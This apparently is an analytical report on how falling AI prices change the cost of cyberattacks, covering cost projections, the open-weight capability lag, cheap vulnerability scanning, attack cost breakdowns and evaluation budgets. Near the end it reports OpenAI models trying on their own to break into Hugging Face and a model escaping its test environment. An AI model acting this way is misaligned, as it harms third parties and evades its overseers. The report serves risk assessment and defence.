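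| Older and newer model | Basis of cost | Months between releases | Older cost | Projected cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 | One narrow task | 4 | $15.17 | $7.04 to $8.87 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro | One narrow task | 5 | $12.50 | $4.79 to $6.39 | $0.28 |
| Opus 4.5, GLM-5.2 | One 100-million-token run | 7 | $85 | $22 to $33 | $46 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Median run on Zero Energy | 2.5 | $429 | $266 to $307 | $168 |

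GLM-5.2's actual cost of $6.12 is only 13% below the projected range. If we count the months to July 2026, when AISI compared the prices, instead of to GLM-5.2's release, the range becomes $5.81 to $7.76 and includes the actual cost. But this test is easy to pass, because annual rates that differ tenfold lead to costs only about twofold apart after four months ($10.52 for an annual factor of 3 and $4.88 for a factor of 30). The result suggests that the method works tolerably well a few months ahead, but it is little help in choosing a rate for a projection of several years.

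DeepSeek V4-Pro cost one-seventeenth of the low end of its projected range. If prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the drop from $12.50 to 28 cents should have taken 20 to 28 months, but it took five. Counting to July instead gives a projection of $2.69 to $4.27, which is still far above 28 cents.

The miss mostly reflects DeepSeek's unusually low prices, so it isn't evidence that cyber costs in general fall by a factor of thousands each year. But an attacker who could buy at those prices needed only one such seller. A smooth trend averages over many releases, and a single cheap model can bring a capability to its target price more than a year ahead of the trend.

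In the comparison on The Last Ones, getting equally far along the attack cost $46, well above the projected range. In the remaining comparison, on Zero Energy, the cost fell faster than projected. It compares GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 4 September, according to the commentator Alex Goryachev, with GPT-6.2 Astra, which Constantin reports followed in mid-November. The median time also fell, from 42.6 hours to 15.4. This is the only one of the four comparisons in which both models completed a whole attack, but it involves one company's models over only two and a half months. Annualized, the fall in cost would be about 90-fold, which is probably too fast to extrapolate for three years.

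None of the four actual costs falls within its projected range, so a factor of 5 to 10 is too narrow a range for any single pair of models. Three are within a factor of 1.7 of the middle of their ranges, a timing error of about three or four months. The fourth, DeepSeek's, is about a twentieth of the middle of its range. Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2 each appear in two of the comparisons, so the four comparisons amount to fewer than four independent tests.

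The longest comparison covers only seven months, which is too short to test a forecast for 2029. Most of the error in a forecast comes from the prices of individual models over a few months, but from the assumed rate of decline over several years. After three years, a cost falling fivefold a year would be eight times as high as the same cost falling tenfold a year.

The method also can't predict a sudden jump in reliability. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview 250 attempts each at turning known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed. Help Net Security reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times. The models were released two months apart. If their runs had cost the same, the cost per success would have fallen about 90-fold in that time. At a projected tenfold fall per year, the same drop would have taken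 almost two years.

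## What stands between cheap inference and cheap attacks?

Cheap AI makes an attack cheap only if the attacker can get a capable model to do the work, and only if the model is the main expense. For many attacks, at least one of these conditions fails. Developers restrict access to their strongest models, open-weight models take months to catch up, and the costs of servers, labour and moving stolen money don't fall with the price of tokens. Defenders also keep changing the systems attackers target.

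### Access to closed and open-weight models

AISI measured the $168 median cost of breaking into Zero Energy using GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, a version the public can't buy. OpenAI launched the public version with tighter limits on riskier cyber requests. Thesis9 reports that a more permissive version is meant only for a smaller group of approved security users, whom OpenAI still monitors. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview by invitation only.

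A closed model runs on servers its developer controls, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. These measures raise an attacker's costs even when they don't stop the attack, because refused runs produce nothing and a banned user has to start again. When Kassianik and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it refused nine in ten attempts before OpenAI verified their account.

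Releasing a model's weights permanently removes most of these controls, as AISI explains, because people can run copies on private machines that the developer can't monitor. Developers can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. Current open-weight models seldom refuse anyway. Refusals did little to hinder AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated network.

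The capability lag is the time between a closed frontier model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. During the lag, an attacker who can't use the closed model for attacks faces an infinite cost per success. When the lag ends, that cost drops at once to whatever the open-weight model costs to run.

The open-weight lag matters most for attacks that are already profitable at today's prices. Suppose a capability costs $300 today and its cost falls tenfold a year, reaching $100 in just under six months and $10 in about 18 months. An open-weight model matches the capability after seven months, at a cost in line with the trend. Attackers limited to open-weight models then reach $100 about a month late and $10 on time. But if breaking into a bank is profitable at $300, the lag gives the bank seven extra months to prepare for these attackers.

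Open-weight models aren't always the cheapest option. *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier* reproduces a May 2026 US government evaluation that compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an inexpensive closed model. Across seven benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Paying 41% more would delay an attacker by less than two months if prices fell tenfold a year.

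### How far open-weight models lag behind

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by 4–7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6–10 months for those released between January and September 2025. Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months falls within the newer interval. The shorter end of that interval comes from AISI's narrow tasks and the longer end from its cyber ranges, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has few of them.

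CAISI's assessments of overall ability, which also cover subjects such as mathematics and science, give similar or slightly longer lags. The May evaluation placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading US models. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

An open-weight model's lag behind closed models can vary widely by task. On AISI's narrow tasks, V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best cyber models even when it was new. Open-weight models may therefore help someone exploit a single flaw well before they can help someone carry out a long attack.

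The joint UK and US assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 found that it was far behind US models on both kinds of work. K3 was the strongest open-weight model that UK AISI and CAISI had tested. They measured it on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, in which a model receives a known flaw and tries to write a working exploit for it. The ExploitBench average for the US models comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

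| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full code execution on ExploitBench, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Full code execution, the most serious outcome the benchmark measures, means the attacker can run any instructions on the target. K3's score of 32% comes entirely from earlier stages, which may be of little use to an attacker who can't complete the attack. K3 never achieved full code execution in 41 tasks, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. Even at 9%, K3 would be cheaper per success only if each run cost less than about a sixth as much as a run with one of the best US models.

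The length of the lag also depends on the level of capability used to measure it. K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. K3 had not caught up at writing complete exploits, so that lag could not be measured. AISI likewise cautions that its figure of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

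The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 lags so far behind on exploits, which would fit Epoch AI's observation that heavily distilled models seem brittle. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the gap more to poorer reliability and efficiency over long operations than to missing knowledge. Both weaknesses raise the cost per success, since an unreliable agent fails more often and an inefficient one spends more on each run.

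K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve a challenge on CyScenarioBench, its set of long attack scenarios. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on it at the end of 2025. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026, so K3 was only months behind them. But K3 solved nothing on FrontierCyber, the test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra found flaws in real products.

By autumn, at least one developer was deliberately limiting its model's cyber ability. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot describes the model as a rival to the top US models in coding. It is unclear how much cyber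 ability a model with strong coding skills loses when its developer leaves out the specialist data.

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that push the absolute frontier of cyber capability forward, but an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra without doing that. China has also proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware (malicious software) and restricting exports of AI tools for finding flaws. Such decisions could lengthen the lag, but only if every capable developer of open-weight models goes along with them, because a single release would be enough to end it.

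AISI has tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so nobody knows how far open-weight models lag at that level. If the lag is 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. K3's failures on exploits and FrontierCyber are reasons to expect a later date.

### Can small, cheap models do the same work?

Restricting access to the best models would achieve little if small open-weight models could already do the same work. In April 2026, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small models could already do much of it. Fort founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws, and so has a commercial interest in the claim.

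Fort gave eight cheaper models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had presented as showcases for Mythos Preview. All eight, including the smallest, which cost 11 cents per million tokens, detected the best-known flaw, a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system. The models did much worse on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. One recovered the whole chain of reasoning, another recovered part of it, and the other six did not.

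Critics replied that the models had been told where to look. Anthropic spent up to $20,000 on a thousand runs on OpenBSD, searching a large body of code that mostly contained nothing of interest. Fort had first isolated the faulty function and explained to the models how it fitted into the system, so the 11 cents did not include the cost of the search. Fort had acknowledged this limit in the article, arguing that a well-designed system around the model would narrow the search.

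In a further test, Fort gave six models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one model was right every time on both the flawed and repaired versions. False alarms are a minor nuisance when someone has already chosen a suspicious function, but they can overwhelm a search. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of 35,000 clean files would produce 350 false reports.

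Fort answered the critics with a second experiment, described in *System Over Model*. A simple program sent every file in the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, to one of OpenAI's cheapest models. The model wrote a short briefing on each file, looked for flaws and reviewed its own findings several times. This scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the accompanying tests cost under $100 in total.

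Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with the help of coding assistants and reported several real bugs. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them, and its security team was still assessing a potentially more serious one that was about 26 years old. In a separate test, six models received the whole file containing the known FreeBSD flaw. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly ignored the repaired version in 17. Using the whole file answers the complaint about isolating a single function, but the test doesn't show that the flaw would have ranked among the few dozen findings that people checked.

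Much of the cost had moved from tokens to checking the findings. If an expert spent two hours on each of 40 findings at $100 an hour, the checking would cost $8,000, at least 80 times the token bill. Repeated scans may also add to the bill. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes running Fort's program on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, both of which appeared to miss the known flaw at first.

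AISLE reports that its full system has since earned it three security advisory credits from FreeBSD, as many as Anthropic received in the same release cycle. This supports Fort's view that a good system and expert staff can make up for a weaker model, though an attacker would have to acquire both.

The dispute is partly about the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. Small models can cheaply list suspicious code, which helps defenders, who often only need to repair it. An attacker usually also needs a working exploit, and Fort's experiments don't show that small models can produce one from start to finish. K3 did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, even when given the flaw, which suggests that writing exploits was still a barrier for open-weight models in July.

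In Compare the Cloud's *The AI cybersecurity cost equation that the Anthropic Mythos debate is missing*, Mark Beare of the security company Malwarebytes argues that the cost of searching widely holds attackers back, and will do so less as inference gets cheaper. Fort's scan suggests that by April 2026, cost had largely stopped being an obstacle to a first pass over a large body of code.

### Costs that tokens do not measure

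Tests on simulated networks leave out much of what a real attack costs. Agents start The Last Ones with access to the network, and the set-up error gave them much the same advantage on Zero Energy. Thesis9 adds that Zero Energy can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. The $168 therefore excludes the cost of choosing a victim and profiting from the intrusion, and perhaps much of the cost of getting in.

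*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, tries to account for the whole attack. It argues that the main risk is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to require a lot of time or expertise. It proposes tracking a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track a basket of goods to measure inflation. Evaluators would identify the most expensive stages of each attack and test how much AI reduces their cost.

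To find those stages, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, without AI. The experts estimated the working days and other expenses for each stage, assuming a Google specialist of median skill did the work. The researchers valued the labour at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

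| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Prepares the tools for the attack | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data, causes damage or pursues another goal | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain control | 9.8% | 4 |
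| Delivery | Gets the malicious code to the target | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | Communicates with captured machines | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 3.2% | 2 |

By these averages, making weaponization free would cut the cost of an attack by 36%. Making reconnaissance free as well would bring the cut to 55%. An evaluator who measured only exploitation, which gets much of the attention in AI tests, would cover about a tenth of the cost.

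The shares are rough because they come from a few experts and from unusually damaging attacks, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry, so they may not describe ordinary crime. Including one espionage campaign, SolarWinds, raises the average share of actions on objectives from 11.0% to 17.6%. The shares also reflect a high salary, and with cheaper labour, expenses such as equipment and servers would make up more of the total.

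The same reasoning applies to the price of inference. If inference makes up a share s of an attack's total cost and becomes f times cheaper, while everything else stays the same, then:

**new total ÷ old total = (1 − s) + s ÷ f**

The invented figures below describe an intrusion in which inference accounts for half of the cost per success.

| Cost per successful intrusion | Today | Inference 10 times cheaper | Inference 100 times cheaper |
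|---|---|---|---|
| AI inference | $300 | $30 | $3 |
| Finding suitable targets | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Servers, accounts and other infrastructure | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Avoiding detection | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Turning access into money | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| Human labour | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| **Total** | **$600** | **$330** | **$303** |

A 100-fold fall in the cost of inference cuts the total by only half. The first tenfold fall saves $270, and the second saves $27. The total can't fall below $300 however cheap inference becomes, so a projection that this attack will eventually cost $10 would be wrong.

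An attack can become profitable even if free inference would only halve its cost. If an attack costs $600 per success, split evenly between inference and other costs, and each success earns $400, the attacker loses $200 per success today. The attack breaks even when inference costs $100, which takes just under six months if the price of inference falls tenfold a year. If each success earns only $250, cheaper inference alone can never make the attack profitable, because the other costs are $300. An evaluator therefore needs at least a rough estimate of an attack's other costs before setting a target price for its AI component.

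Inference's share of the total cost varies greatly between attacks. For thefts from smart contracts, inference may be nearly the whole cost, so projections from AI prices apply to them most closely. Extortion has other costs, because the attacker has to negotiate with victims and collect payments without getting caught. Some costs other than inference also fall per attack as the number of attacks grows. A $6,000 set of servers adds $60 to the cost of each of 100 successful intrusions, but only 60 cents to each of 10,000.

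#### Human labour and scarce expertise

Costs other than inference can fall too. Irregular points out that an AI model can ease the shortage of skilled attackers by helping with the steps that used to require a specialist, while a person directs the rest. In the invented example, this would reduce the $60 for labour and perhaps the $50 for avoiding detection.

Two tests by RAND, a US research institute, show how quickly the need for skilled people can shrink. In the first, participants had eight hours to attempt hacking challenges with the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone, even among those with technical backgrounds, solved the harder challenges.

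For the second, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process stalled.

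At $25 an hour, eight hours of a person's time is worth $200, at least ten times what the agent cost. Most of the people also failed. A projection based on token prices would have missed this saving, because it came from models becoming able to do the work.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That inference is reasonable, but they didn't repeat the experiment with novices, who might struggle to recognise when the agent has gone wrong. The challenges also had no defenders, so the results can't show how much skill an attacker needs against active defenders.

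Evidence from real attacks suggests the same. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), AI can now carry out much of an intrusion, with people needed only for critical decisions. Its examples include a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. Booz Allen sells cyber services to governments and presses for more spending on them, so its broader conclusions call for some caution. Still, if one operator can supervise many intrusions at once, the labour cost of each could fall as fast as its inference cost, at least for a while.

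### Defences change while prices fall

A fixed capability level describes performance against unchanging targets, but real targets change. Once an organisation patches a flaw, an exploit for that flaw no longer works there, however little it costs.

*DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* (Tsarimi, 2026) describes a small test by the security company Enclave. The model took control of all 11 vulnerable targets for a total of $4.65, or about 42 cents each, but failed against all four targets that Enclave had repaired. Five of the 11 successes used routes that the designers hadn't planned, so the vulnerable targets may have been easier than intended. Four repaired targets are too few to show how dependable repairs are.

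Not everyone installs patches promptly, and Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled attackers can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. They also saw one AI model save time and money by building on a different model's earlier progress against the same target. An organisation that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may therefore be cheaper to attack again.

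The capability lag gives defenders a chance to act before attackers get the same tools. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also formed Project Glasswing, a group of technology companies that would use the model to find and repair flaws in critical software. Fort reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. If users install it in time, each repair removes a flaw that attackers could have exploited with a later open-weight model.

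Defenders can estimate how long a security improvement would offset falling inference prices. On CAISI's ability scale, making a target 400 points harder divides an attacker's odds of success by ten, so a model that succeeded half the time would then succeed 9% of the time. If each run cost the same, the cost per success would rise 5.5-fold. Falling prices would cancel that increase in about nine months if they fell by a factor of 10 a year, or in about 19 months if they fell by a factor of 3.

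Once success rates are low, targets would have to become roughly 400 points harder every year to keep the cost per success constant while prices fall tenfold annually. No published series tracks how hard typical company networks are on this scale, so it is impossible to say whether defenders are keeping up.

Irregular doubts that attackers and defenders benefit equally from better AI. Attackers can concentrate on the weakest point, while defenders have to review every change and investigate every alert across the whole system. Cheaper attacks also produce more alerts, which can overwhelm the people who check them. But defenders can use AI to test their systems continuously, and they have access to their own code and networks.

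Defence can be demanding. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried on their own to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fought off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. Booz Allen describes a completed intrusion into a live network, in which a model found new flaws and escaped its test environment. The accounts differ on how well the defence worked, but the open-weight models that worry security agencies evidently helped the defenders.

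KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. That speed makes sense if attackers can soon turn a known Linux flaw into a working exploit in under a day, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A system patched after a week would then be exposed for most of that week.

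Following good practice may not be enough on its own. Constantin reports that AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, that the NCSC reviewed its design, and that it used many recommended defences. GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in every time, though no security team was responding. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include active defenders, although such tests would cost much more to build and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

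## How much should evaluators spend to see what will soon be cheap?

Evaluators can find out what attackers will be able to afford in a year or two by spending heavily on tests of today's models. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI made this case in a short May 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. He argued that reasoning models do better the more a user spends on running them, so finding out what they can do is expensive. Thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year. But once a model has shown a new ability, the price of that ability falls quickly. Evaluators who spend less on testing may miss abilities that many people can soon afford.

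Cottier relied on Epoch AI's estimate that prices fall 9- to 900-fold a year, and acknowledged that the trend might not last. The argument still works if prices fall only fivefold a year. It does depend on large budgets revealing abilities that small ones miss, and there is good evidence that they do so in cyber tasks.

### What larger budgets reveal

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to let an agent run for long, because most models soon got stuck and a larger budget mainly added cost. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. Each had run models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of its private cyber tasks, with AISI allowing up to 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowing 1,000 steps. Both let the agents condense their earlier work, since a long run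 produces more text than a model can read at once.

In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If k is the gain per doubling, then:

**success rate with N tokens = success rate with M tokens + k × log₂(N ÷ M)**

In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which implies a k of about 5.4 points per doubling of the budget. A fivefold increase in the budget would then add 12 or 13 points, and a tenfold increase would add 18. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because no model can succeed more than 100% of the time.

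About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. The longer runs were still fairly cheap, costing about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. Evaluation becomes expensive because evaluators need many tasks and several runs of each. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to measure success rates precisely, and that some of the improvement may come from the software around the model.

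AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how a model's token budget affects its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with a given probability. At 80% success, the horizon of the strongest models rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. When the token budget is small, the longest tasks are the first that models fail to finish. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens.

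Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, found a similar effect in 2026 with a different set of tasks. The study grew out of work by one of Lyptus's founders, described in *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), which estimated in June 2025 that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. That estimate used one attempt per task and human times worked out largely with AI assistance. All the longer tasks came from hacking competitions.

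The new study used seven benchmarks, including some based on flaws in real software. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that ten offensive security professionals helped estimate how long each of 291 tasks would take a human expert. The researchers ran each model on the tasks, fitted a curve to its success rate as tasks got longer, and found the task length at which the curve fell to 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, that length was 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that it rose to 10.5 hours with 10 million tokens.

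The larger budget probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, explains that Lyptus re-ran only the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. A second attempt raises the chance of success even without extra tokens. If a model solves a task half the time, two independent attempts give it a 75% chance of at least one success.

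The 10.5-hour figure is also an extrapolation, because the longest task in the summary takes 6.8 hours. AISI's 14-hour figure has the same weakness, since its longest task takes 12 hours. Even so, the two studies' results are similar. Each doubling of the token budget made the horizon about 1.6 times as long in AISI's tests and 1.7 times as long in Lyptus's.

### The rising cost of the best performance

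Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of the best performance rises 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen while the price of any fixed score falls. In their example, if prices fall tenfold but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Some evaluations are expensive. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. Running all of SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, costs thousands of dollars with some models. Gundlach and colleagues worry that small academic groups can no longer afford such evaluations.

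The share of progress that depends on higher spending varies by subject. Higher spending accounts for roughly half of the progress on GPQA Diamond. On SWE-bench Verified, record scores improved only 12% faster than scores adjusted for cost, although the comparison uses very few models. If cyber tasks are like software repair, most new abilities come from better models, and evaluators can't see them early just by spending more on an old model.

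#### Is the cost a lasting burden?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the best models will stay expensive to run. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* examines reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Charts OpenAI published for its first reasoning model suggest that using 100 times more computation when the model is run raises a mathematics score from about 20% to 80%. Achieving the same gain through RL would take about 10,000 times more training.

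Reinforcement learning (RL) was good value while it made up a tiny part of the cost of training. Ord estimated that by October 2025 it had grown so large that another tenfold increase would multiply the total cost of training several times over. That leaves longer runs as the main way to turn more computation into better results, but unlike training, which a developer pays for once, they have to be paid for every time.

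Two months later, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated what AI agents cost per hour of human work replaced, using a chart of software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but about $120 an hour, the same as a human engineer, on tasks that take two hours. Ord warns that the chart relied on estimated prices for OpenAI's models, so the true costs might be several times lower.

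Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the burden is real but temporary. Every model in Ord's comparison was among the best at its release, so the comparison could not show how cheaply later models do the same work. Epoch AI gives the hypothetical example of an AI copying the web interface of a complex economic model, which costs $50,000 when it first becomes possible. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fall fivefold a year, it costs $10,000 and then $2,000. Epoch AI's real examples include the falling cost of reaching a given FrontierMath score.

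Epoch AI also thinks Ord's figure of 10,000 rests on too little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and better training methods may have improved the returns to RL since then.

The two positions are largely compatible. Ord accepts that users could wait for a new ability to get cheaper, and Epoch AI accepts that hard tasks are expensive at first. Epoch AI's point about falling prices matters more for attackers, because few of them need the best performance as soon as it is available. Ord's point about high initial prices matters more for evaluators, because paying those prices gives them a chance to see abilities that attackers can't yet afford.

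### A rule for setting the budget

The falling price of a fixed capability level can be turned into a test budget. Suppose an attacker can spend B on AI for each target. With an annual reduction factor of r, a capability that costs C today will cost C ÷ rᵀ in T years, so the attacker can afford it if C is no more than B × rᵀ. To see what that attacker will be able to do in T years, an evaluator should therefore spend:

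**test budget today = B × rᵀ**

For an attacker with $100 and a one-year horizon, this gives an evaluation budget of $500 if costs fall fivefold a year and $1,000 if they fall tenfold.

| Annual reduction factor | Test budget for a $100 attacker in six months | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $173 | $300 | $900 |
| 5 | $224 | $500 | $2,500 |
| 10 | $316 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 13 | $361 | $1,300 | $16,900 |

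By this standard, many current tests are too small. Each of AISI's 50-million-token runs cost less than $60, while an attacker with $100 could spend all of it on one target today.

The budget covers everything spent on a target, including failures. At the $85 that AISI paid for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6, a $1,000 budget could buy either 11 separate runs or a single run of about 1.2 billion tokens. If one run in ten succeeds, an attacker with $100 can afford one run today and has a 10% chance of success. After a tenfold price drop, the same attacker could afford 11 runs and would have a 69% chance of at least one success.

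Evaluators can calculate that from the success rate of a single run, without paying for 11 runs each time. But they do have to pay for the very long run, because nobody can yet reliably predict its result from shorter ones. Such runs are practical. AISI cites a test by Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software and made progress that earlier models could not.

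#### What a full evaluation would cost

Most of the money goes to unsolved tasks. If a model solves 55 of a suite's 70 tasks at an average of $10 each and uses the full limit of $1,000 per run on each of the other 15, one pass through the suite costs $15,550. Ten passes cost about $155,000, and doing this for seven models a year costs about $1.1 million. That is close to the scale Cottier suggested, though these success rates are invented and a suite of harder tasks would cost more.

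Evaluators can also use one expensive run to learn what smaller budgets would have achieved, by checking how much the agent had spent when it succeeded. Kassianik and colleagues did this with their hacking challenges. They had not told the agents the spending limits, so a lower limit would not have changed the agents' behavior before it stopped them. Most of GPT-5.5's successes cost less than the lower limit they tried, while Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash gained more from the higher one. An evaluator who saw only GPT-5.5's results might wrongly conclude that the smaller budget was enough for every model.

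The rule also limits how far Ord's rising costs affect the evaluator. The budget for anticipating what a $100 attacker could do in a year stays at $500 to $1,000 as long as prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, however expensive the best performance becomes. The budget has to grow only if attackers spend more or prices fall faster.

Looking much further ahead is poor value. For two years, the budgets in the table range from $900 to $16,900, so most of the money would go toward covering uncertainty about how fast prices will fall. Testing each new model with the one-year budget would usually be a better use of the money.

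### How well the rule predicts

The rule assumes that extra spending on today's model shows what a cheaper model will do later. AISI's tests on The Last Ones give a rough way to check this. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released over 18 months. With 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed an average of 9.8.

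Someone applying the rule to GPT-4o in August 2024, with an annual factor of 5 to 10, would have used 11 to 32 times as many tokens to see 18 months ahead. In AISI's tests, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by at most 59%. Even if GPT-4o had gained that much from each tenfold increase in its budget, it would have completed only about three steps, so the test would have missed most of the progress. This comparison holds the number of tokens constant, not the cost, but a difference in token prices is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

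In AISI's tests, raising the token budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, also lengthened the time horizon from 2 hours to 14. If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, the larger budget should show what the smaller one will achieve in 16 to 22 months. But The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens was doubling every 67 to 91 days. At that pace, it would reach 14 hours in six to eight months, so the larger budget would give less advance notice than the 16 to 22 months estimated from falling costs.

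The rule can fail on ordinary benchmarks too. Gundlach and colleagues report a case where a model costing 10 cents matched mathematics performance that had cost $1.00 three months earlier. With an annual factor of 10, the rule would have set a budget of only 18 cents to see three months ahead. This drop was sudden and faster than the average rate, but attackers benefit from such drops too.

In all three cases, the rule underestimated what a small budget would soon buy, so an evaluator should treat the result of such a test as a minimum. Using a factor of 30 instead of 10, which means spending $3,000 to estimate what an attacker with $100 could do a year from now, would allow for a faster fall in prices but would not make up for abilities that today's model lacks.

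#### Tasks that extra spending does not solve

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL training can enable a model to do things that its predecessor could not do with any amount of computation. Where that happens, testing the predecessor would have given no warning, whatever the budget. AISI's second cyber range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, may be an example. The best models of February 2026 averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. AISI reports that by May, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the range in three of ten attempts. Nobody knows whether one of the earlier models would have completed it with a few billion tokens, but their results gave little sign that a model would do so three months later.

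Sometimes the older model can do the task, but so rarely that evaluators following the rule would still miss it. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.6 would have needed about 160 attempts to have the same chance of success as one attempt by Mythos Preview, which was released two months later. With an annual factor of 10, evaluators following the rule would have spent only about 1.5 times their normal budget to see two months ahead.

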